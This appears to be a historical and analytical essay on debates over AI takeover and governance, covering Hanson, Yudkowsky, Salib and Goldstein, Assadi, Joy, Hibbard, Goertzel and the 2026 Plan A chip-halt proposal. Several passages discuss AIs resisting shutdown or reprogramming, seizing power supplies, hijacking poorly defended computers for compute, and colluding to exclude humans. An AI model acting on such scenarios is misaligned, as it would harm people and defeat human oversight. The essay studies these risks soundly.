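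Sandberg thought the proposal assumed that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that safety lies in letting as few beings as possible handle them. Atkins denied this, saying he would dislike even a small catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. This reply weakened his position, because preventing a loss from which humanity can recover cannot justify giving one mind power over all matter, as preventing extinction might. He was more persuasive when he said that surviving the nuclear age so far proves little about a world in which six billion individuals have far greater powers. He added that Sandberg carried the burden of proof as much as he did, and Sandberg had conceded that his own alternative was "complex, messy and hard to analyse".

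### Hanson on law before values

Sandberg's society would contain minds with very different aims, and he did not explain how they would settle their disputes. Hanson thought they could use law and trade, as people do. When the subject came up in December 2008, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of "little black boxes", agents that resembled humans but cost less to build and run. Yudkowsky wanted to examine how the agents worked inside and to consider minds designed very differently.

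In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson replied that critics usually accuse economists of putting too little humanity into their models. The standard agent is selfish, knows everything and makes no mistakes, so to a first approximation economists cannot tell whether their agents are AIs or humans. He agreed that AIs would differ from humans in that they could copy themselves, keep backups and run at different speeds, and might open their minds to inspection to prove that they meant to keep a promise. But he cautioned that a mind might make itself believe its own false promise before the inspection, so it might also have to supply an audit trail showing where its beliefs came from.

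Yudkowsky had also claimed that an economy of genuinely selfish people would fall apart, or at least have to spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson thought it would spend somewhat more and survive. He suspected that this disagreement explained why Yudkowsky feared AI even if no single project raced ahead. But Hanson's list of the usual simplifying assumptions includes perfect enforcement of every deal. Economists drop that assumption when they have reason to, and they have one here because the dispute is about whether anyone would enforce a deal between a powerful AI and a weak human.

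Hanson developed the argument in October 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*. When he had asked his law and economics students what kind of future robots they wanted, most preferred weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, were more willing to accept impressive robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson asked his readers to imagine that they had to leave their country and choose another. He thought they would look for a place where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and live without much fear of theft or violence, and doubted they would study surveys of the inhabitants' values.

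Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want law-abiding robots to be as capable as possible, because capable partners are worth more to trade with. Once robots were far ahead, people would be like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few skills to offer and dependent on the robots to respect their property. In a rich enough universe, he thought, human savings could buy a "comfortable if not central place", provided the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law that they used with humans. Foresight Institute's short note *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values* recommended Hanson's post as one of the better accounts of how the Singularity should work out.

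One reader asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other values as well. Hanson's position is compatible with doing so. Its practical advantage is that people who had no part in building a robot would find it much easier to check whether it has kept a contract than whether it shares their values.

Another reader pointed out that for 6,000 years people with swords had turned small advantages into power over nearly everyone else. This reader argued that fair markets arose only where something stopped the elites from cheating, so Hanson's law would need effective ways to prevent centralised power. The reader thought this was possible only if AIs were plentiful and competed with one another. Hanson could be fairly relaxed about this because he expected technical progress to spread among many developers, but if he was wrong, there would be no independent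 powers to support the law.

### Would stronger minds respect human property?

In Hanson's scenario, retired humans are safe only if the robots that could take their savings choose not to. A reader of his 2008 post said he would need extremely strong arguments to believe that people could rely on inherited property rights among superintelligent beings. Two recent defences of that idea try to provide such arguments.

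In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that peace between humans and AIs depends on trade. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston and Goldstein a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. They consider AIs that are at least as capable as people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Under present law, a company owns its AI and has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it if its goals are wrong, so the AI has good reason to resist. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if they ignore each other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

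An agreement not to attack would not help, because no court would remain after an attack to hear the victim's complaint. Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI might, for example, trade a vaccine for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

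That sum treats a distant trade as equal to one made today. Salib and Goldstein write that parties who discount the future will in general just need more trades, but this is often false. If each trade is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. A 0.1 per cent chance at each trade that the relationship will end is therefore enough to make attack the better choice. The payoffs are only illustrative, and parties who make thousands of trades a day might easily have a δ that high, but an AI that expects to outgrow its human partners soon would not.

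Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium, so the two sides also have to trust each other. Let *V* be the total value of continued trade and *p* the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Peace is the better choice when *pV* > 5000*p* + 1000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 1000/(*V* − 4000). When *V* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will keep the peace. When *V* is 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could itself build trust, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

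Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could have something to sell even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, it does better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does little good once humans have nothing left to sell.

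Even then, weak humans might keep something if conquest were destructive. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys a fifth of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both gain from a settlement that gives each of them more than that. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war destroyed only 1 per cent, the AI could expect about 98 per cent from fighting, and humans could not bargain for more than about 2 per cent. That share might still fund Hanson's comfortable retirement if the economy had grown enough.

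They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their affairs private, because each could upset the balance. Their proposal therefore also needs an authority strong enough to detect violations and stop them. The resulting world would have many owners, but it would be safe only while human institutions could restrain the most powerful owners.

*The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, is by Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. He asks why the other forty-nine American states do not seize Alaska's property, worth roughly a trillion dollars, when they could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that owners everywhere would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He argues that AIs that owned property would have the same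 reason not to rob humans, and he does not assume that AIs will want to hire anyone. He adds that if AIs could demand wages, companies would have to train AIs that wanted to repay their costs, which would give the companies a commercial reason to get the AIs' goals right.

Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. He says in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that industrial output fell by 80 per cent. Russia was also recovering from a world war and fighting a civil war, so expropriation cannot account for the whole fall.

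The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could draw an obvious line by respecting the property of those who produce something and taking it from everyone else. Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI of increasing ability. The weakest still has work but will one day be obsolete and live on its savings, so it should oppose any rule that lets the others rob those who no longer produce anything. Filan noted that this argument works only if AI keeps improving after humans are obsolete. He also thought old AIs might be easier to upgrade than humans. Assadi replied that a digital emulation of a human should be about as easy to upgrade as an AI.

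Assadi accepts that a single AI able to defeat everyone would have no practical reason not to steal everything. He puts the chance of a runaway improvement in software at 5 to 10 per cent. A group of AIs that coordinated perfectly could also steal everything, but he doubts that any group will coordinate that well. Even rational parties fail to agree when they cannot reveal what they know or bind their future selves. Neural networks are too opaque to serve as proof of an AI's intentions, and a "treaty bot", a machine the parties build together to enforce an agreement, might contain a hidden back door. If AIs could let one another inspect their minds, as Hanson suggested in 2008, they would find it easier to keep the peace, but also easier to agree to exclude humans, who could not offer the same proof.

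Assadi points out that unequal parties often leave each other alone. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his property. But both are subject to a state that could punish either of them. Another of his examples counts against him. In the 1830s, President Andrew Jackson's administration took the lands of the Cherokee and other tribes that had treaties with the United States. Assadi argues that this harmed the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars with them grew worse. But white Americans did not lose confidence in their own property. Owners can feel safe while others are robbed, as long as everyone can tell who belongs to which group, and biological humans would be easy to tell from AIs.

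Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that withholding rights from AIs would make the division between humans and AIs more dangerous. He cites slave revolts, including Haiti's, after which the country's first emperor ordered the killing of all the French there in 1804. Of the seizures he considers, he finds the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausibly in the takers' interest. Tasmania's people had been isolated for about 12,000 years when a far more powerful society suddenly arrived. He expects humans to be safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations that also contain people, so he thinks AI property rights would do more good if the takeoff is slower.

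## Regulation, renunciation and a temporary guardian

Some members of the group, and some outsiders who influenced it, proposed giving up dangerous research, regulating it by law, or appointing a guardian for a limited time. They wanted neither a permanent machine ruler nor an unsupervised balance of powers. Under each plan, somebody would still decide what others may build, but the plans differ greatly in who that would be.

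### Joy's relinquishment

In 1998 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was alarmed to hear the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that people would merge with robots. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He added that these technologies need no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might let an individual do damage that had once required a state.

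Joy rejected two other ways to escape the dangers. Emigrants into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow them. Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared it would attack the biosphere itself, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. He thought the only realistic course was "relinquishment", limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

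His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for any other country. The treaties of 1972 on biological weapons and 1993 on chemical weapons built on that decision. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to police, because companies were developing them for profit. Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would need a code like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report violations.

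The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. The United States could do without the weapons it gave up because it kept its nuclear ones, whereas giving up AI would have meant giving up the enormous wealth it was expected to bring. Joy also observed that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles permitted work, and in 2000 nobody could have told an inspector which AI programs were dangerous.

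Joy wanted inspection to be centralised, but he wanted nobody to possess the dangerous technology. He wrote approvingly of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, an American plan to transfer nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The historian Richard Rhodes thought the plan could have prevented a secret arms race without an armed world government. The version that went to the United Nations in 1946 failed.

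### Hibbard and the Singularity Institute

Hibbard thought AI could not be banned but would almost certainly be unsafe if unregulated. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and had trusted the most advanced projects to attract the researchers best able to make AI safe. Hibbard replied in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003; SIAI was the Singularity Institute) that researchers would not choose an AI's values. Wealthy organisations would hire the researchers, buy their ideas or read them in the journals, and governments might seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than $5,000 ones, and their owners would design them to pursue profit or military power. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force governments to regulate these owners,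 through an agency that monitored AI development.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented humanity fairly, so there was "nothing to fight over". Builders who fought over its values anyway would only show that they did not understand what they were building. He listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected them all:

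- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has access to much the same designs.
- No AI improves itself rapidly, so it does not matter which one comes first.
- Builders can easily and reliably give an AI any morality they like.
- Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- The public can identify design choices on which its interests conflict with the builders', and these conflicts matter more than the builders' greater competence.

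Yudkowsky said that if AI turned out like this, he might write it off as "ordinary politics". But the list did not describe Hibbard's view exactly. Hibbard explained on 26 May that he also expected intelligence to increase very quickly in the end, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines. He thought the public would notice these machines and demand action. Designers would then have to prove to regulators that their systems were safe, as the makers of other dangerous products do, and AIs that had passed could help check more advanced ones. Illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while lawful ones might get help from a federal programme on the scale of the defence budget, then about $400 billion a year. Hibbard called countries outside the system "a disturbing problem" and could offer only the hope that democracies would spread and cooperate.

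Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe outcome, and said that no supporter of regulation had yet done so. Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high risk of doing nothing and that he did not claim to know all the answers, though he later supplied a draft. His standard was that AIs should learn to value human happiness, which a regulator could not easily check. This was a gap in his proposal, because an agency that cannot recognise a dangerous AI can only enforce paperwork requirements on its builders.

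By the end of May, the argument had turned to democracy. When a correspondent wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew, Hibbard (2003) thanked him for his honesty and replied that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. A Congress ignorant of AI could certainly pass bad laws, but its members, unlike the institute's programmers, were elected, and voters could replace them.

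Hibbard later joined the institute without changing his mind about politics. According to his list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he won its prize for the best safety paper at a 2012 conference and became a research associate that December. In the July 2012 *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, he wrote that he worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately learned its wealthy masters' values and dominated everyone else on their behalf.

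### Hughes and the politics of transhumanism

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, also wanted democratic governments to manage the new technologies. In *The Politics of Transhumanism*, which he announced on the Extropians list at the start of 2002, he wrote that Extropians generally dismissed catastrophic risks as easy to fix or worth taking. He blamed this on their belief in the Singularity, which he compared to the Second Coming. He argued that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action and would elevate a technically skilled elite while probably wiping out everyone else.

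Yudkowsky replied on 6 January 2002 that the list's history contradicted this. He said that he was the Singularity's keenest advocate, yet had probably been the most worried person in a debate about how to defend the world against self-replicating nanomachines. He added that Singularity advocates were a separate group within transhumanism, and that some of them, such as Goertzel, were progressives. Den Otter, who wanted to save himself and a few allies, had found almost no support. Yudkowsky also rejected Hughes's claim that collective action was lacking, citing the work of the Singularity Institute.

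The reply shows that Yudkowsky was not complacent, but not that the other Extropians took the risks seriously. Hughes's charge had some basis, since More's 1991 essay did not cover violations that nobody would survive, and Sandberg trusted that countermeasures would emerge. Hughes and Yudkowsky also meant different things by collective action. Hughes meant citizens acting through politics, while the institute was a small private group that hoped to act on everyone's behalf.

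Hughes described his alternative in a 2005 lecture on "democratic transhumanism", printed in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006). He wanted governments to assume that people would adopt the new technologies, to make those technologies available to everyone and to prepare for the harm they might do. Citizenship would depend on being a person, whether human, posthuman or machine, so that different kinds of mind could live together without civil war. In a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, whose abstract the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published, he proposed that governments and computer-security firms build detectors and countermeasures for machine minds, modelled on the networks that respond to computer viruses. His plan would concentrate less power than Hibbard's, because existing authorities would do the monitoring. But security firms usually learn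 about a virus from its early victims, and a machine mind that improved itself within hours might leave them no time to do that.

### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky (2008) explained his general distrust of political plans in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies by whether they need the cooperation of everyone, of a majority, or of a single group with enough talent and money. One defector can defeat a plan that needs everyone. Campaigners can sometimes win over a majority, but only with years of effort and some luck, and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. He thought local strategies, which need only a single group, were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

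Joy's plan needs the cooperation of nearly everyone who could build the forbidden machines, while the plans of Hibbard and Hughes need majorities in the countries that matter. Yudkowsky's comparison measures only how hard a strategy is to start, not how likely it is to work once started or what happens if the people running it are wrong. Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft of the same chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". A local strategy is especially vulnerable to this mistake, because a small group that overrates its own understanding has nobody to stop it.

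### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was far beyond existing science, but he also doubted that governments could restrain technology without help from a machine. If the United States stopped developing AI, he expected China and Russia to see an opportunity rather than an example. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would protect people from their own inventions while they worked out how to create a good Singularity. He gave it these powers:

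- intelligence above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
- access to surveillance systems throughout the world, online and in physical space;
- control of a huge number of robots, with connections to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars;
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of common goods;
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.

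He also specified limits:

- strong inhibitions against changing its original goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a strong inhibition against any action that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance;
- a duty to consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

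The Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it would have to control the world before it could hand over that control. The limits on its unpopular actions and its time in power don't change this, since Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be democratic or temporary. The time limit is also less firm than it looks, because only the Nanny could enforce it. Goertzel suggested that people might launch the Nanny again if they still had no answer after 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), his academic paper on the idea, also considers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity for ever.

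Goertzel's case depends on the Nanny being much easier to build than a Friendly superintelligence. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. Goertzel has a partial answer, which is that a machine that never radically rewrites itself does not have to keep its goals stable while doing so, a problem he considered one of the hardest. But somebody still has to specify the goals correctly. To determine what a strong majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance", the Nanny would have to predict humanity's considered judgement, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from his own machine.

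The Nanny's limits also handicap it as a guardian. When someone asked how it would notice a rival smarter than itself, Goertzel compared the Nanny to a bright person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison holds only while every rival is far less intelligent than the Nanny. A hidden project that reached the Nanny's level could keep improving itself rapidly, while the Nanny could not, so the Nanny would have to catch every such project early.

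Goertzel admitted that the plan would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else (a local strategy), or the most powerful states would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had. He preferred an open, international and democratic process, partly to stop the developers from hiding an override that made the machine obey only them. Asked what would happen if somebody found a fatal flaw after the launch, he answered, "Oops." He also said the whole idea irritated him and called it "odious", as he thought government was.

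### The turn to an international halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had once argued that political strategies were usually too difficult and that one skilled group should act, but he was now asking the world's governments to act together. His fear had changed less than his strategy. In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, he had already written that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because enough computing power might let people create an AI without understanding it. A local strategy can address that danger only if a careful group finishes a safe machine first. If no group is close to doing so, somebody has to stop all the others, so a halt would have to put large collections of computer chips under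 international supervision.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*, also called "Plan A". In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

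*Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor who was not speaking for the project, explains the mechanism. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can jointly control the supply. They would trace the existing chips, move them to licensed data centres and send inspectors to each other's sites. The project estimates that these measures would locate 98.5 per cent of the chips. If one side hid the remaining 1.5 per cent, it would have about one sixty-sixth as much computing power as the inspected chips provide. The project calculates that the side hiding them would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage.

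The two governments set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and have those AIs work on making more powerful ones safe. The plan limits the delay because treaties break down, hidden projects advance and better technology makes dangerous AI cheaper to train. The contributor points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The governments also restrict AI-driven growth to monitored zones, because even a modest difference in growth could upset the balance between them. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would grow by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years.

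Plan A also meets Yudkowsky's old demand for an enforceable regulation. Inspectors can count chips to check that they go only to licensed sites, and officials do not have to judge an AI's morality. Because chip production is so concentrated, two governments might achieve what would once have required nearly everyone's cooperation. Hibbard was right that the powerful machines would be enormously expensive and belong to large organisations, which makes them easier to regulate. This advantage will shrink if dangerous AIs can one day be trained on a university's computers.

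The planners wanted to prevent both extinction and rule by a small group. The contributor says they hoped to avoid a future in which uncontrolled AI either ends the world or leaves it under a permanent "techno-oligarchy". In Plan A, several companies therefore keep building AIs at the monitored sites, and everyone in the world can use the results. An introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lists spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible among the plan's aims.

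But the plan would concentrate power in the US and Chinese governments, which would control the chips and the ceiling. Other countries would join as observers with little say. At first this would not be a singleton, since either government could leave. Around 2040, once people were very confident that the AIs were safe, they would give the AIs final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders kept control of everyday policy. An AI that carries out most instructions but refuses a catastrophic one does much the same job as the Sysop, except that governments would have agreed to install it and researchers would have had years to test it.

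Semafor reported early criticism from "accelerationists", who want faster AI development and reject the belief that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The plan's planners think China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But that tie would require the United States to give up its lead, which is a political weakness in the plan. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good decisions.

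## Could one project outrun the rest of the world?

Under Plan A, the leading country would give up its lead, and how much it would lose depends on how much a lead in AI is worth. Much of the older dispute depended on this too. If no project can get far ahead, other powers will have time to build their own machines. No machine could then take over the world by surprise, and a singleton could form only by agreement or after a long contest. If one project can get far ahead, its builders may settle everyone's future when they choose the machine's goals, and nobody else will be able to correct them.

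Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the world to slow down AI until someone worked out how to give a machine stable, desirable goals. Hanson's (2012) comment on their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* replied that either every team would have to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use them and then stop all the others. To stop the others, a team would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

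In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Yudkowsky expected that, within weeks or hours, an AI could improve enough to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He noticed that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson objected to the claim that it would happen in one place. Hanson thought the world economy might double every month after the next great economic transition, but he expected many firms and countries to speed up together.

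### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. Firms use tools to make better tools, and occasionally a set of tools improves very quickly because each one helps improve the others. Hanson thought that no more than three of these bursts had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to start another, keeping its main improvements private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

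The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including about computers. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart saw the potential of computers before almost anyone else, and he had a skilled team building tools to improve its own tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

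Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, but for a different reason. A word processor makes it easier to move sentences around, but the writer still has to think of them. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's labour went into handling the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would shrink to 2 per cent. His team also took nearly all its technology from outside. A group that makes 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and becomes 50 per cent more productive, speeds up its own progress by only half a per cent. An AI might escape this limit if it could do more and more of the research itself.

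Their disagreement was now partly about a measurable quantity, the share of its own progress that a project can produce internally. Hanson expected that share to stay small. In his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he excerpted during the debate, he argued that futurists habitually imagine too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that need nothing from Earth, though people show little interest in building easier ones in Antarctica. Drexler, for example, imagined factories that make almost anything on the spot. Hanson suspected that people still picture their ideal home as the small, largely self-sufficient tribe of their ancestors.

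He thought that belief in a local takeoff required assuming that progress in some field depends only on advances a small group can keep making by itself, and that this progress would be enough to let the group take over the world. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, he wrote, but small connected groups remain far more capable.

The essay is convincing about isolated projects, but a leading AI project would not have to isolate itself. It could buy chips, electricity and scientific journals and still keep its discoveries secret. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies sell services without selling their source code. Hanson's argument works better against the idea that a machine could take over without anyone noticing. He observed that the more geographically spread out manufacturing is, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needs undetected. Yudkowsky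 answered that it could order custom proteins by post and use them to build molecular machinery. Hanson replied that this assumed a week-old machine could turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 with a parody, the "city-ularity". He noted that the land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city was organised, which nobody fully understood. He imagined some geniuses discovering a deep theory of cities, building a vastly better city, and using the profits to conquer everyone. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because a good city depends on getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

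Yudkowsky thought a few discoveries would matter much more to AI progress than the details. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of his and Hanson's predictions, he guessed at a live debate in 2011 that existing AI was about ten insights away from a machine that could rapidly improve itself, and that perhaps only one or two of those insights were important. If he was right, a small team with those insights could overtake a large industry that lacked them.

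### When the designer redesigns itself

Yudkowsky's main argument was about an AI that can improve the process that produced it. Natural selection built human brains, brains invented science, and people used science to build bridges. In each case the results improved much faster than the process producing them. The scientific method changed how people think, but it did not rewire their brains. But if a programmer asks a sufficiently advanced AI to find a better way to store its own memories, the AI can install the answer in itself and start on the next problem with a better mind.

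Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest every year, the total interest received grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, so *dy*/*dt* = *my*, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used this to argue that past growth is a poor guide to an AI's growth, because people achieved it with brains that stayed about the same. He did not think such an equation could describe a real AI.

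Yudkowsky expected an AI that rewrote itself either to stall or to take off. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up once and then has nothing more to gain. Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat wrote, improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled. A steady pace between stalling and taking off would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which Yudkowsky called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

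Self-improvement could lead to many outcomes between a stall and an explosion. Suppose capability *y* grows according to *dy*/*dt* = *my*^*p*, where *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Capability doubles at regular intervals only when *p* is exactly 1. When *p* is greater than 1, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time, though a real machine would hit physical limits first. If *p* is only slightly above 1, growth can look like an ordinary exponential for a long time. When *p* is less than 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is one half, for instance, capability eventually grows roughly with the square of time.

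Yudkowsky had another reason to expect a jump, which did not depend on the shape of this curve. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already identified. It might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and suddenly gain much more computing power. The AI would not have to be a genius to do this, but it would have to be good at breaking into computers before it was good at designing minds.

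Hanson answered that earlier transitions had also opened up new ways to grow, so the question was how much this one resembled them. He distrusted theories invented specifically for the distant future. He thought economists' ideas about growth and innovation were a safer guide because economists had tested them on many cases close at hand. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well.

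### What chimpanzees could not copy

The arrival of human intelligence was Yudkowsky's best historical example. *Surprised by Brains* is his dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years and have just noticed early humans. One predicts that brains will eventually be able to design a complex machine in centuries, while evolution has needed hundreds of thousands of years for each complex adaptation. The other finds this absurd and doubts that humans would leave chimpanzees behind. It argues that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genes with humans, so they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, and that humans would gain by trading with them even if chimpanzees were worse at everything.

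A few million years of evolution were enough for humans to leave chimpanzees far behind. Yudkowsky noted that the human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. He inferred that a large gain in ability need not require an enormous increase in resources. He was more cautious about whether intelligence has a threshold at which one last change makes a mind far more powerful, and said the evidence only "lightly suggests" it.

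Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind humans because useful genes cannot cross from one species to another. Human inventions have spread by imitation and communication as well as by conquest, so the first people to have an invention have gained a smaller advantage over everyone else. He had already pointed out that one early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, while farming and industry produced much less extreme winners. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily. If AIs could copy one another, an advance as large as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees might still leave them roughly equal.

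Yudkowsky answered that even if AIs could trade improvements with one another, people could not install those improvements in their own brains. In an economy of self-improving AIs, he wrote, humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". He thought several AIs might take off together, compromise with one another and use up the biosphere without caring about humanity. So even if Hanson was right that no single project would win, people would still need the AIs to respect their property, for the reasons Hanson gave in *Prefer Law to Values*.

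### Would AIs share what they learn?

The case for a single winner therefore depended heavily on how easily AIs could copy from one another. In December 2008 Yudkowsky argued that such copying would be difficult. Two AIs that see an apple and form their own concepts of it effectively think in different languages, he wrote, even if the same programmers built both. He pointed out that a researcher starting an AI program might import raw data but would not buy another program's learned knowledge. The designs he saw at conferences had so little in common that an improvement to one would usually be useless to the rest.

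In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in a confusing variety of forms. Inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before most people settled on the designs that now look obvious. As standards emerge, competitors make smaller changes to a common design and can use one another's work. He added that even a good design would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and that loners who start from scratch seldom beat established groups that share their improvements.

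Carl Shulman showed that a project might pull ahead even if everyone used the same basic design. He considered the first project able to run brain emulations, Hanson's ems, that cost less than human researchers. Let *s* be its stock of knowledge in years of research, *h* its computing hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Then *ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as the project learns. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times as much hardware would cut a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. A government could provide that increase by giving the project much of the country's computing capacity.

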